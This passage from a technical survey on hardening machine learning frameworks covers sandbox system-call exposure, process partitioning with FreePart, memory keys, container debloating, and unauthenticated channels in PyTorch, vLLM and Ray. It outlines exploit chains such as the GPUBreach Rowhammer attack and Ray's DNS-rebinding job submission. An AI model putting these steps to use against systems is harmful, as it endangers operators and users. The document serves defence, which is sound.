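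*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured five products with their default settings. The gVisor process could make 84 different system calls to the host. The process behind E2B, which uses small virtual machines, could make 55, while the container product Daytona had no system call filter. The paper also checked 14 kernel features that attackers have exploited. Code inside gVisor could reach five of them, code in E2B seven and code in Daytona 11. But two other products based on virtual machines exposed 11 and 12, so the type of sandbox alone doesn't determine how many features are reachable. A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, and in a virtual machine it may belong to the machine's own kernel rather than the host's.

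System-call filters are too coarse to replace MOAT's allowlists. Digregorio and colleagues point out that they have difficulty allowing a call for one file and refusing it for another. When the model needs only a few files, it is simpler to use a container that hides the rest.

Like any restriction on the whole process, these barriers leave a hijacked model with all the access the owner gave the sandbox. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for a hosted version of gVisor, warns that databases and other services the sandbox can reach need their own protection. It also warns that programs that make many small system calls may need more computing power.

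### The GPU driver

A GPU weakens most of these barriers because the program has to send commands to the driver, which runs in the kernel with full privileges. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, gVisor passes the commands it supports to the host's driver and blocks the rest. Programs that spend most of their time on the GPU hardly slow down, but gVisor is "much less effective" against flaws in the driver and adds no hardware isolation, so its developers tell users to keep the driver up to date. Google Cloud also advises against letting sandboxed workloads take turns on one GPU, since the GPU doesn't fully isolate them from each other.

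Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, showed how far an attacker can get through a GPU. Starting with an ordinary user's program, they gained control of the whole host:

1. The program accesses certain rows of GPU memory so often that a bit changes in a neighboring row, an effect known as Rowhammer.
2. It arranges for the changed bit to fall in a page table, which determines what memory a process can use. The program can then read and change all the GPU's memory, including other users' data.
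3. It makes the GPU write false values into an area of the host's memory that the GPU shares with the driver.
4. The driver trusts those values and writes outside a buffer in the kernel, which lets the program obtain superuser rights.

Many computers have an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. The IOMMU didn't stop this attack because it used memory that the driver has to share with the GPU. MOAT would probably also record little of the attack, since it traces system calls and most of the work takes place on the GPU.

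The attacker must run their own GPU code, which a malicious pickle could do but a graph of standard operators ordinarily couldn't. Lin and colleagues demonstrated the attack on one GPU model, Nvidia's RTX A6000, with error correction turned off. Error correction makes the attack harder but may not rule it out. It uses about 6% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%, and the team found two cloud providers that left it off by default. The steps against the driver also worked on two other GPUs, though only with simulated bit changes. Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver check everything it receives from the GPU, which would block the final step.

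Giving a virtual machine a whole GPU moves the driver into that machine's own kernel. An attacker who exploits the driver then controls the virtual machine but still has to escape from it. Some exposure remains even in confidential computing, where hardware protects a virtual machine's memory from the host's owner. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) lists attacks on the GPU and on its connection to the processor.

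## Can a framework be split into isolated processes?

A framework can be split into isolated processes, at least for the image-processing and machine learning programs on which researchers have tried it. FreePart, a research system from 2023, divides a framework's functions among four processes according to what they do with data. It slowed 23 programs by an average of 3.68%. An attacker who takes over one of these processes still controls everything inside it. Nobody appears to have tested the design on models as large as today's, and there is no sign that PyTorch, TensorFlow or Keras has adopted it.

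### A crafted exam paper

*FreePart* (Ahad, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with OMRChecker, a program that grades multiple-choice exams. A teacher gives it scans of the students' answer sheets and a template with the coordinates of the answer boxes. OMRChecker reads each scan with `imread`, a function in the computer-vision library OpenCV. It then compares the marks with the teacher's answers and writes the scores to a file.

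Suppose a student submits an image that exploits a memory-safety bug in `imread`. OpenCV and OMRChecker share a process, so the student's code can change the coordinates in the template. OMRChecker then looks for marks in the wrong places and might read every B as an A. A second bug, in the function that displays pictures, lets the student crash the program.

Running OMRChecker in a container or virtual machine wouldn't protect the scores, because the template and the faulty function would both be inside it. The barrier has to be within the program, between the template and the function.

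### Where to cut

Ahad and colleagues compare FreePart with five older approaches on OMRChecker, which uses 86 framework functions. The table gives the amount of data that moved between processes and the total running time.

| Where the cut runs | Processes | Data moved | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application code, separating functions only | 3 | 0.1 GB | 54.3 s | The template shares a process with `imread` |
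| Application code, separating functions and data | 5 | 21.9 GB | 88.8 s | The program constantly fetches the data it has isolated |
| Around the whole library | 2 | Almost none | 54.9 s | A flaw in one library function exposes all the others |
| Around every single function | 87 | 42.7 GB | 121.8 s | Every call copies its data |
| Around regions of memory | 1 | None | 54.1 s | A crash still stops everything |
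| Around each type of function (FreePart) | 5 | 0.4 GB | 55.6 s | Functions of the same type share a process |

Moving data accounts for nearly all the difference in time. FreePart and the single-function design each sent 12,411 messages, but the single-function design moved about 100 times as much data. For one 1.7 MB image, it made 203 transfers totaling 355 MB. Compared with the memory-region design, which moves no data, both slow designs took about 1.6 extra seconds per gigabyte moved.

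Isolating a piece of data works well when the program seldom uses it, as with OpenSSH's private key, but the same method can fail in a program that uses the data often. OMRChecker consults its template in a tight loop, so isolating the template and the current image takes more than 800 messages for each answer sheet.

Most of the older approaches also need a programmer to mark where to divide the code or which variables to protect, and an automatic tool to work out which statements depend on which data. A mistake can break the program. When Ahad and colleagues isolated only the functions in OMRChecker, the display function stored its window in a variable that the other processes couldn't reach.

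The comparison covers only one program. FreePart's developers chose it, and they acknowledge that it may not show the other techniques at their best.

### How FreePart divides the work

FreePart cuts between the framework's functions and leaves the application's own code in one piece:

1. It sorts the functions into four types by their data flow. Loading functions copy data from a file or device into memory. Processing functions only read and write memory. Visualizing functions use windows on the screen, and storing functions copy data from memory to a file or device.
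2. It starts one process for each type and keeps the application in a fifth. When the application calls a framework function, FreePart intercepts the call and forwards it to the right process.
3. It gives each of the four processes a list of permitted system calls, and the operating system refuses all others.
4. When the program moves on to a different type of function, FreePart makes the protected data from the previous stage read-only.
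5. When one function's result goes to another, FreePart passes along a reference. It copies the data only when the receiving process uses them.

In OMRChecker, three functions fall under loading, 75 under processing, six under visualizing and two under storing. The template stays with the application. A student who exploits `imread` gains control of the loading process, which can't access the template. A crash in the display function stops only the visualizing process.

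FreePart does the sorting automatically. It examines the framework's source code, then runs the framework's examples and tests to find data flows that it can't find from the code alone. For the four frameworks Ahad and colleagues studied, these runs covered 80% to 92% of the functions, and none of their test programs used the rest. The analysis took an hour per program on average.

Some functions don't fit into one type. A TensorFlow download function writes a file and then reads it back, which looks like both storing and loading. FreePart classifies the function as loading because the file is only temporary. A function that converts an image to grayscale may be useful at any stage, so FreePart runs it in whichever process handled the calls around it, which avoids sending the image to another process and back.

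### Fewer permissions for each process

A typical framework function needs about six system calls. FreePart allows each process all the calls its functions need. For OpenCV, that means 43 calls for the loading process, 22 for processing, 27 for storing and 56 for visualizing. Grouping functions by type keeps the lists of allowed calls short because functions of the same type tend to need the same calls.

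Start-up is a complication here, as it was for the monitor MOAT. The first call to a display function opens a connection to the windowing system, and the first call to many other functions loads extra libraries. These steps require powerful system calls that the functions never use again, so FreePart runs every function once and then removes permission to make those system calls.

Neither the loading process nor the processing process may write to disk or send data over the network, so an attacker who finds valuable data in their memory has no direct way to get it out. Both can still open and read files, and Ahad and colleagues describe no limit on which files. For a few system calls that can reach many kinds of device, such as `ioctl` and `connect`, FreePart also checks what the call would operate on.

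### Do real programs fit four types?

Ahad and colleagues based FreePart's design on two studies. They read the code of 56 popular programs on GitHub and found that all of them load data, process it, and then display or store the results. Video programs repeat the cycle. Each stage only reads what the previous stage produced, so FreePart can make older data read-only without breaking the program.

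The second study sorted 241 CVEs from August 2018 to February 2022 by the type of function affected. TensorFlow accounted for 172 of them, the image library Pillow for 44, OpenCV for 22 and NumPy for three. All four types of function had vulnerabilities, but most were in loading and processing functions. On average, the 56 programs called only 1.4 vulnerable loading functions and 2.9 vulnerable processing functions.

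The studies provide good evidence for splitting programs like the photo-labeling service. They provide less evidence for splitting a language-model server, which handles many requests at once and keeps intermediate results in memory between steps. Most of that work would count as processing, so splitting the server by the four types would leave most of it in one process.

### What the tests found

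Ahad and colleagues applied FreePart to 23 programs that use OpenCV, Caffe, PyTorch or TensorFlow. They reproduced 18 known vulnerabilities and built attacks from them, and FreePart stopped every attack. All the programs still passed their own tests.

The slowdown ranged from 2.6% to 4.9%, with an average of 3.68%. Without delayed copying, it would have been 9.7%. Delayed copying helps this much because applications rarely read intermediate results. They usually pass one function's output straight to the next, so more than 90% of copies could skip the application's process.

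FreePart was tested on a drone that follows an object with its camera. A crafted image could crash the unprotected program, and the drone would fall. With FreePart, only the loading process crashed, so the user could still land the drone or let FreePart restart the process. Another image was crafted to change the drone's speed from 0.3 to −0.3, which would make it fly away from the object. The attack failed because the speed was stored in the application's separate process.

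In some of these tests, Ahad and colleagues assumed a fairly strong attacker who already knew the exact memory address of the target data, which a real attacker would often have to discover. But the flaws they list for the main tests are all in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and the TensorFlow ones only crash the program. For PyTorch, they built a malicious model that tried to start endless copies of its own process. FreePart blocked it because no processing function needs the system call that creates a process.

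### Why a fifth process was expensive

More partitions should confine an attacker more tightly, so Ahad and colleagues also tried dividing OMRChecker's functions into more than four. They generated 7,750 random divisions for each number of partitions from five to 25. Going from four partitions to five raised the average overhead by a factor of 1.4, and the worst division raised it by a factor of 16.

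Two drawing functions caused most of this overhead. OMRChecker calls them repeatedly in a loop, one to draw rectangles on the answer sheet and the other to write text on it. When both functions run in the same process, the image stays there. If they run in separate processes, the image has to move between them each time the program switches between drawing and writing. Neither function had a known vulnerability, so separating them added little security in this case.

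The result doesn't show that four processes are best for every program, because the divisions were random. A programmer who kept the two drawing functions together could add a fifth process with much less overhead. FreePart supports such finer divisions, but someone has to design them by hand. An image decoder with a long history of flaws would be a sensible candidate for its own process, since a program usually calls it only once per picture.

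### What an attacker still controls

An attacker who hijacks a process can run code in it and change any of its data. In the photo service, an attacker who used a malicious picture to take over the loading process couldn't reach the results folder or send anything out. But they could tamper with other users' photos as they arrived, so that the model labeled pictures the users had never sent.

Ahad and colleagues correctly argue that corrupted data passed to the next process is just another crafted input, but the processing functions have vulnerabilities too. An attacker who controls the loading process can send them any data, including arrays that no genuine image file could produce. The attacker might then take over both processes by exploiting a flaw in each. The published tests don't include such an attack.

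If FreePart sorts a vulnerable function into the wrong process, an attacker who exploits it gains access to data that the function should never have reached. The program may also slow down, because the function keeps fetching data from other processes. Ahad and colleagues checked the sorting for their 23 programs by hand and found no errors.

Even the right process for PyTorch's `load` function is debatable. Their list of examples puts it under loading, which matches its data flow, but in the malicious-model test they ran it in the processing process because the processing functions depend on the loaded model. This avoids moving the model between processes, but code hidden in a model file then runs in the same process that handles every input the model later receives.

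Making data read-only takes some manual work. FreePart includes the layout of common structures such as OpenCV's image type. For a structure that the application defines, like the exam template, the programmer has to specify where its data are in memory and which functions create and use it. FreePart also needs to reanalyze a framework after every update.

### GPU memory and large models

Ahad and colleagues tested FreePart on a machine with an Nvidia RTX 2060 consumer GPU, but they don't discuss GPU memory. FreePart makes data read-only through the operating system's permissions for ordinary memory, which don't control what GPU code writes to the card's memory. The process that handles data processing would presumably hold the model, the current input and the GPU code together.

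GPU work can be split between processes, since PyTorch can already share a GPU tensor between them without copying it. In a forum thread, *Tensor sharing across multiple venvs*, a PyTorch developer described this feature as stable mainly because nobody had touched it for a long time, and suggested that a user with unusual needs write their own version. Sharing also weakens the isolation between processes, because a hijacked process could change the tensor while the other is using it.

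*Guardian* (2024) isolates different users' applications that run on one GPU at the same time. Such applications ordinarily have to share a GPU context, which is the driver's record of a program's memory and pending work, so they can write to each other's data. Guardian sends all their GPU requests through one trusted process and adds checks that keep each application's GPU code inside its own memory. This slowed frameworks such as PyTorch and Caffe by 4% to 12%, averaging 9%. Guardian treats each application as a single unit, but similar checks might separate the parts of one framework.

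FreePart's 23 programs include face trackers, image generators and the object detector YOLOv3. The machine had 32 GB of main memory, less than many current language models need for their parameters alone. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. Moving it between processes once would take nearly four minutes at the rate measured for OMRChecker. An operator might accept that delay at start-up but not for each request.

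A model's parameters could stay in one process while only short texts went in and out, so the ongoing overhead might be lower than for images. Two other features of FreePart look harder to scale. It gives each thread of the application its own set of four processes, which could mean several copies of the model. It also saves the state of some processing functions at intervals so that it can restart them after a crash, and frequently saving the state of a large training job would be slow.

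### Isolation within one process

Another approach keeps everything in one process to avoid moving data. Melara (2019), in *Intra-Process Least Privilege and Isolation for Emerging Applications*, argues that developers rarely split programs because they would have to restructure the code and the messages between its parts would add overhead. In 85 open-source Python programs for small connected devices, the median program had libraries nested 25 levels deep. Of the 50 libraries these programs used most, 82% included C or C++ code.

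Melara's system Pyronia gives permissions to individual Python functions. It works as follows:

1. The developer writes a policy, for instance that only the function `recognize_face` may read the file `face.jpg`.
2. When the program asks to open a file, use a device or contact another machine, a modified Linux kernel intercepts the system call.
3. The kernel obtains the call stack, the chain of Python functions that led to the request.
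4. It checks that chain against the policy and permits or refuses the request.

Pyronia keeps the call stack in a protected area of memory so that a library written in C can't forge it. In three test programs, Pyronia needed at most 28.1% more memory. Melara calls Pyronia's slowdown moderate and thinks users wouldn't notice it on devices that only collect data in the background.

Pyronia is better suited to defending a framework against malicious dependencies than against memory-safety bugs. It isn't designed to stop attacks that redirect a program's execution through its existing code, a common way to exploit such bugs. The policy also covers only the functions the developer imports directly, so if `recognize_face` calls an image decoder, the decoder can read `face.jpg` too.

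### Hardware memory keys

Some processors can isolate areas of memory within one process. *Optimizing Intra-Container Communication with Memory Protection Keys* (2025) describes Intel's version. The program tags each page of memory, a small block of fixed size, with a numbered key. A register in the processor records what the current thread may do with the pages under each key. The program locks or unlocks an area by changing the register, which is much faster than having the operating system change the pages' permissions. OMRChecker could lock its template this way before each call to `imread` and unlock it afterwards, without copying anything.

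The keys have practical limits. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) tested them on an Intel server processor. Only 16 keys are available, which would be enough for FreePart's four types but not for OMRChecker's 86 functions. They protect whole pages, so they can't separate small objects that share one. Changing the key on a page takes about 450 processor cycles because it involves the operating system. Reusing keys is also risky because pages stay assigned to a key after a program frees it, so any code that receives the key next can access them.

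*Complets* (2026) identifies a more basic weakness in both Intel's keys and Arm's equivalent, which is that they don't separate privileges inside a compartment. Code in one compartment can run the instruction that unlocks the others. A hijacked `imread` might therefore unlock the template, unless some other measure keeps it from reaching that instruction. *Complets* proposes a way to program the next version of Arm's hardware that would support stronger isolation, including protecting parts of a program from each other and isolating code generated while the program runs.

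Memory keys don't restrict files or network connections, so they must be combined with a system-call filter or something like Pyronia's policy. Melara's second system, Griffin, combines keys with a policy inside an enclave, an area of memory that the processor shields from the rest of the machine. Ahad and colleagues suggest using such techniques inside FreePart's processes. Someone would still have to decide which functions and data belong together.

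Programming languages can also supply the barrier. Kogias, Payer and colleagues propose enclosures, a language feature that lets developers limit what an imported library can access. *SandCell* (2025) uses the compiler to isolate parts of programs written in Rust, a language with built-in protection against memory errors. It can give each request to a web server its own sandbox, which would address the photo service's problem of one user's picture endangering another's. But frameworks are written mostly in Python and C++, so SandCell wouldn't apply to most of their code.

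### What software in use already does

The Firefox browser shows that developers can isolate libraries in widely used software. According to slides from 2025 published by Qualcomm, Firefox began isolating libraries on Mac and Linux in February 2020 and did so on all platforms, with about 200 million users, by December 2021. It isolates code for tasks such as font rendering, audio playback and decompression. A compiler adds instructions that keep each library's memory accesses within its own region, so the library runs in the browser's process but can't access the rest of that process's memory. The libraries need no changes, and isolating each one takes a few days of work, mostly on checking the data it returns.

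A framework's developers could start the same way, by isolating the image and audio decoders that handle untrusted files. A decoder has a simple job and returns one result. Operators would be much harder to isolate because they constantly exchange large arrays and do much of their work on the GPU.

AI service operators that separate processes today tend to do so between models. Cloudflare runs many models on shared GPUs and gives each one its own process, memory limit and GPU context, but it does not split the framework inside each process. If one model uses too much memory, the system stops and restarts it without disturbing the others.

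*MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* (2026) separates functions from the start. It is a framework for federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without pooling their data. Each institution runs three isolated containers, for coordination, machine learning and cryptography. The machine learning container has no access to the network or the cryptographic keys, so a flaw in an operator wouldn't directly expose either. The framework's designers acknowledge that the separation may add complexity and communication time. All the machine learning code also shares one container, so the part that reads a file isn't isolated from the part that runs the model.

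## Does decoupling or removing modules make a framework safer?

Decoupling alone doesn't make a framework safer, because decoupled modules usually still share memory and permissions. But it lets users leave out modules they don't need, which helps if an attack depends on one of them. In a study of 15 machine learning containers, deleting unused files removed about three quarters of the known vulnerabilities but only about a fifth of the critical ones.

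### A clean interface without a barrier

A chip maker who wanted TensorFlow to run on new hardware used to have to change TensorFlow's own code and maintain a special version of it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Pluggable device for TensorFlow*, proposed moving the hardware-specific code into a plug-in, a separately installed library. It works as follows:

1. The user installs the plug-in in a folder that TensorFlow searches.
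2. When TensorFlow starts, it loads the plug-in's library into its own process.
3. TensorFlow calls the plug-in's start-up function, which reports the type and number of devices.
4. When a program uses a device, the plug-in supplies a table of functions for jobs such as reserving memory and copying data. TensorFlow calls them without knowing how they work.

This is good decoupling. A companion design, *StreamExecutor C API* (Revinskaya, Koanantakool and colleagues, 2020), is also meant to keep the interface stable, which makes it easier to update TensorFlow and the plug-ins separately.

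But the plug-in loads into the framework's process, so it gets all the framework's permissions, as code added to PyTorch's dispatcher does. TensorFlow's source code describes a similar arrangement for plug-ins that add operators, whose code becomes available "in the TensorFlow process". If the photo-labeling service used such a plug-in, a flaw in it could expose the users' photos even though the interface has no function for reading them.

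A plug-in can also replace TensorFlow's built-in GPU support by registering its device under the name "GPU". Programs written for an Nvidia card then use the new device without any changes. In the original design, the user had to uninstall the plug-in to use the Nvidia card again.

Isolating a plug-in would mean moving it to another process, as FreePart does with groups of framework functions. The narrow interface would help, because developers would know which calls have to cross the process boundary. They would still have to replace the direct function calls with messages and handle the data structures that TensorFlow and the plug-in currently share in memory.

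### What the designers wanted

Jiang and colleagues wanted existing programs to run on new devices without special builds, and their design document doesn't mention security. TensorFlow's *PluggableDevice* (2021) named Intel as one of the first companies to release a plug-in. The work was part of a larger plan to turn several parts of TensorFlow into plug-ins, including its networking code and file systems. Maruseac (2019) designed the interface for the file systems in *Modular Filesystems C API*. In *Fwd*, a message to developers of networking plug-ins, Yi (2019) expected more flexibility and less duplicated code.

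PyTorch has a similar arrangement for back ends, the code that runs its operators on a particular kind of hardware. Its dispatcher reserves an entry called PrivateUse1, and PyTorch (2023) explains how to use it for a back end kept outside the main project. Users originally had to import such a back end by name. Ji's *Autoloading Out-of-Tree Extension* describes how PyTorch 2.5 and later can load installed back ends automatically, including those for Intel's Gaudi and Huawei's Ascend chips.

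PyTorch's developers introduced automatic loading because manual imports complicated the user's work. The drawback for security is that, without the import line, someone reading the program can't tell which outside code it will run, because that depends on what else is installed on the machine.

Decoupling can make testing easier. In *The interoperability Standard of Third-party Backend Integartion Mechanism*, fffrog and hipudding propose keeping a small sample back end in PyTorch's repository so that developers could test the connection to outside back ends without owning every supplier's hardware. These tests would check the interface but not the suppliers' code.

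Intel uses a shared interface, PJRT, to support its GPUs in TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, according to Google's *PJRT Plugin to Accelerate Machine Learning* (2024). Google says this simplifies integration and makes programs portable. A flaw in shared plug-in code could affect users of all three frameworks, although one fix could also reach them all.

### Keras without TensorFlow

Keras 3 can run on TensorFlow, PyTorch or JAX, and newer versions can also make predictions with Intel's OpenVINO. Keras's developers chose to support several back ends for better performance, access to each framework's tools and a wider audience for published models. They don't list security among their reasons, and they call each additional back end a large burden to maintain.

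The separation still lets a cautious user choose which frameworks to install. The photo service could run a Keras classifier on OpenVINO, which only makes predictions, and might not need to install a training framework. It would then avoid any flaws in the frameworks it did not install. The separation was incomplete at first, because the preview release that Keras described still needed TensorFlow for some ways of preparing data.

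Changing the back end doesn't remove flaws in Keras itself. The `safe_mode` bypasses described earlier were mostly in the code that rebuilds a model from its description, which Keras uses with every back end. The layer that loads a separate TensorFlow saved model is an exception, since it presumably can't load the model on a machine without TensorFlow.

The Keras rewrite has 45,000 lines of code instead of 135,000, according to Keras (2023). This leaves less code for people to maintain and review, but a user who chooses PyTorch as the back end also depends on PyTorch's far larger codebase.

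The Transformers flaw of June 2026 is better evidence that leaving out a component can prevent an attack, because it affected only users who had installed the optional `kernels` package. But `kernels` is a product of modular design, and the attack misused the downloads it enables.

### Unused files in 15 containers

People often distribute machine learning software as container images, which package a program with all the files it might need. Zhang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, examined 15 containers with TensorFlow or PyTorch versions from 2020 to 2022. They measured how much of each container one job used:

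1. They ran the job, such as training an image classifier, and recorded its system calls.
2. They used the recording to list the files the job had opened.
3. They deleted every other file and checked that the job still worked.
4. They looked up which known vulnerabilities belonged to the deleted files.

Unused files, or bloat, made up 36% to 80% of each container's size, and more than half in 13 of the 15 containers. The largest share was in a PyTorch container used to adapt the language model BERT. Zhang and colleagues compared three containers before and after trimming and found almost no change in accuracy or running time. The trimmed containers could be downloaded and started up to 3.7 times as fast.

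The deleted files accounted for 66% to 99% of each container's known vulnerabilities. The table adds up the counts for all 15 containers, so a vulnerability is counted once for every container that has it. Several of the containers came from the same image.

| Severity | Before trimming | After trimming | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 250 | 197 | 21% |
| High | 2,219 | 1,270 | 43% |
| Medium | 11,953 | 2,343 | 80% |
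| Low | 4,620 | 875 | 81% |
| Negligible | 935 | 28 | 97% |
| All | 19,977 | 4,713 | 76% |

Trimming therefore worked worst where it mattered most. In the official TensorFlow image, for example, it removed only one of the 13 critical vulnerabilities.

The amount of material deleted was also a poor predictor of how many vulnerabilities were removed. Four of the containers used that same TensorFlow image, which had 1,612 vulnerabilities. After being trimmed for four different jobs, they ranged from 2.2 GB to 4.0 GB, but each still had 425 vulnerabilities.

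### What the vulnerability counts leave out

Most of the reported vulnerabilities were in general-purpose packages, although machine learning packages took up most of the space. One container for serving a model with TensorFlow went from 887 vulnerabilities to eight. Of those 887, 462 were attributed to a single package, `linux-libc-dev`, which contains descriptions of the Linux kernel's interfaces used for compiling software. These entries are probably flaws in the kernel itself. A container uses its host's kernel, so deleting the descriptions wouldn't fix such flaws, and more than half of this container's apparent improvement may have no effect on its security.

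Zhang and colleagues ask whether machine learning packages are safer or have just been examined less closely. Reporting practices probably explain part of the difference. The scanner found 218 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow 2.6.0 and one in PyTorch 1.12.1, but TensorFlow's developers were unusually active in publishing advisories at the time.

The scanner also matches known vulnerabilities to installed packages, so it can't find unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues counted a vulnerability as removed if its files were gone, and they didn't attack the containers before and after the removal. The counts don't show how many of the original vulnerabilities an attacker could have reached through the job's ordinary inputs.

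Two existing trimming tools also caused failures. DockerSlim broke the containers by deleting GPU libraries that the jobs needed. Cimplifier failed on some complex jobs because it missed files that those jobs had opened, so the researchers had to improve it before they could finish the study.

### Removing code from inside a library

Deleting whole files works well when a package separates its functions into different files. In several of the containers, a job used less than 1% of cuDNN, Nvidia's 1.55 GB library for neural networks. It mostly needed one 155 KB file, so the tool could delete nearly all the rest. But PyTorch's main GPU library is a single 841 MB file, so a tool that deletes whole files has to keep all of it.

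*The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025) presents Negativa-ML, a tool that removes unused code from within such files. It runs a job and records the name of each GPU function the first time the CPU requests it. One GPU function can start another that this recording misses, so the tool keeps the whole block of code around each recorded function. It overwrites the other blocks with zeros and also removes unused CPU code.

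The researchers tested the tool on ten jobs using PyTorch, TensorFlow, vLLM and Transformers. It removed 66% to 75% of the GPU code and 46% to 72% of the CPU code, which reduced total library size by 40% to 55%. When the researchers reran the jobs, the trimmed libraries gave essentially the same results as the originals. The biggest speed gain was for a short prediction job in PyTorch, which took 44.6% less time because there was less code to load. Most training jobs took about as long as before.

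These savings may add little security. For every job, at least 80% of the GPU blocks that the tool removed were for other GPU models. The machine's GPU couldn't have loaded them, so an attacker couldn't have run them on it. The cuts to CPU code look more promising, since the tool removed about 93% of the functions in PyTorch's libraries, but Zhang and Ali-Eldin didn't measure how many vulnerabilities those functions contained.

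### When does less code mean less risk?

Removing code helps most when an attacker could have reached it. TensorFlow's file-reading operators are good candidates for removal, since a malicious model can call them. If the photo service's copy of TensorFlow lacked these operators, the four attacks by Zhu and colleagues would probably fail. The owner would have to run a trusted model to decide which operators to keep, since a tool that monitored a malicious model would keep the operators that model used.

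Code that a program never runs is less dangerous, but it can still help an attacker who has already found a way in. Attackers sometimes chain together small fragments of existing code, known as gadgets, to control a hijacked program. Removing unused code can eliminate some of these gadgets, along with general-purpose tools that an intruder might use. But it doesn't change the process's permissions, so an attacker who can run arbitrary code may manage without the removed code.

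Removing code also risks removing functions that a program needs. Zhang (2025), in *Debloating Machine Learning Systems*, distinguishes code that no program can use from code that only some uses need. A compiler can usually identify the first kind by analysis. Tools for the second kind mostly rely on watching the program run, so a short test may miss functions that the program needs only occasionally.

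For example, if the owner of the photo service trims its libraries using a test with only ordinary photos, the tool may remove the error-handling functions for damaged ones because they never ran. A damaged photo could then crash the service, so the owner should include invalid inputs in the test. Some tools disable unused code without deleting it, which makes a mistake easier to reverse.

A library trimmed for one model may also lack functions that the next one needs. Zhang and Ali-Eldin compared the functions that five jobs used in PyTorch's main GPU library. For each pair of jobs, they divided the number of functions both used by the number either used, so a score of 1 means complete overlap. Scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 for CPU functions but from 0.06 to 0.42 for GPU functions, where even training and running the same image classifier scored only 0.42. An owner who replaces the model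 would therefore have to trim the libraries again and repeat the tests.

Splitting a framework into optional packages avoids some of this trouble, because its developers decide which functions belong together and can test each combination. However, users then have to trust more suppliers. TensorFlow, for example, lists separate plug-ins for graphics hardware on Apple and Windows computers. An attacker who compromises one of these packages can reach everyone who installs it. The photo service can avoid this risk by not installing plug-ins it doesn't need.

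## How far should the parts of a distributed or serving system trust each other?

The parts of a distributed or serving system should trust each other less than they usually do. Many frameworks execute commands from any program that can connect to their internal channels, because their developers expected a private network to keep attackers out. That protection can fail, as when a web page was able to send commands to software on a developer's computer, or when one project's example configuration opened its cache server to the whole network. A private network is still necessary, since some of PyTorch's channels have no other protection, but authentication and safer message formats would stop many attackers who get past it.

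### How a model is spread over processes and machines

An inference engine can split a model that is too large for one GPU across several GPUs, on one or more machines. With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs combine their partial results. With pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a different group of layers and passes its output to the next GPU. Data parallelism divides incoming requests among several complete copies of the model.

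Some engines also separate the two stages of answering a request, which is called disaggregated serving. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. If different machines handle the two stages, the prefill machine has to send the decode machine its KV cache, the stored intermediate results that save the model from processing the prompt again.

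The processes therefore exchange large arrays, such as the KV cache, and small control messages, such as an instruction to start a request or free some memory. OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* describes both in one part of vLLM, where the GPU side sends the cache and the CPU handles the control messages. Sending pickles is the quickest way to write a control channel in Python, since they can hold almost any object, but whoever sends a pickle can run code on the machine that reads it.

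### Why the channels have no locks

PyTorch's distributed functions don't check who is connecting, for performance reasons, but PyTorch's policy doesn't say how much authorization or encryption would slow them down. Debian's maintainers accept that the functions are for internal use only. They list the disputed flaw CVE-2024-48063 as a "non issue" and have left it unfixed.

vLLM uses PyTorch's distributed functions, so it has the same weakness. According to vLLM's security guide, all communication between the machines of a vLLM installation is insecure by default, and operators must put those machines on an isolated network. An answer on vLLM's forum, *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*, describes the sockets (connection points for messages) between the engine and its worker processes as not exposed for external access.

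The guide is less reassuring about PyTorch's TCPStore, a small server that helps the processes find each other and share settings. By default, it accepts connections on all of the machine's network interfaces. vLLM may start it even when the whole model runs on one machine, so an operator who isn't building a distributed system can still end up with an open port.

PyTorch's TCPStore listens on all network interfaces by default, which caused a vulnerability in vLLM 0.6.5 through 0.8.4. An operator could give vLLM a private address for transferring the KV cache, and vLLM's developers intended the service to be reachable only from that private network. PyTorch's developers had intended TCPStore to listen on every interface, so the service was exposed on the others too. The flaw affected only one optional transfer method used with vLLM's older engine.

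### Ray: a web page sends a job to the developer's computer

Ray is a framework for running Python programs, including machine learning jobs, across many machines. Developers also run it on their own computers for testing. A job is code that Ray executes on request. According to the advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), Ray's developers decided long ago not to add any authentication to the web addresses that accept jobs.

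The assumption was that outsiders couldn't reach a service on the developer's own machine. But the developer's browser runs on that machine too, and it executes scripts from every site the developer visits. Ray had one defense against this. Programs identify themselves in a part of each web request called the User-Agent header, and Ray refused requests in which it began with "Mozilla", as it normally does for browsers. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* explains why this wasn't enough. The attack combines a changed header with DNS rebinding, which misuses the system that translates site names into network addresses:

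1. The developer visits a malicious site, or an ordinary site that shows a malicious advertisement. The browser looks up the attacker's site name and loads a script from the attacker's server.
2. The attacker changes the address behind that name to the one that means "this computer". The browser still treats it as the same site, so the script may send requests to it.
3. The script replaces the User-Agent header, which the web standard for such requests allows.
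4. Ray doesn't recognize the request as coming from a browser, accepts the job and runs the attacker's code.

The advisory lists Firefox and Safari as the affected browsers. When a developer starts Ray by hand, it usually has all the developer's permissions, so the attacker's job could read source code and saved cloud passwords. Ray 2.52.0 fixes the vulnerability.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates the flaw "Important" instead of "Critical" because the attack needs both DNS rebinding and some action by the user. But the user only has to open a web page, which developers do all day. Two days after the advisory appeared in November 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded that a proof of concept existed. Hexnode, which sells device-management software, reports that CISA has since confirmed real attacks and added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on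 August 17, 2026. A fix had been available for almost nine months by then. Federal civilian agencies must deal with flaws listed in the catalogue by a deadline.

### LMCache: a pickle inside a safer format

LMCache is open-source software that stores KV caches so that engines such as vLLM can reuse them. It can run inside a single vLLM process, where it opens no port. In multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server that the engine's workers contact through ZeroMQ, a messaging library.

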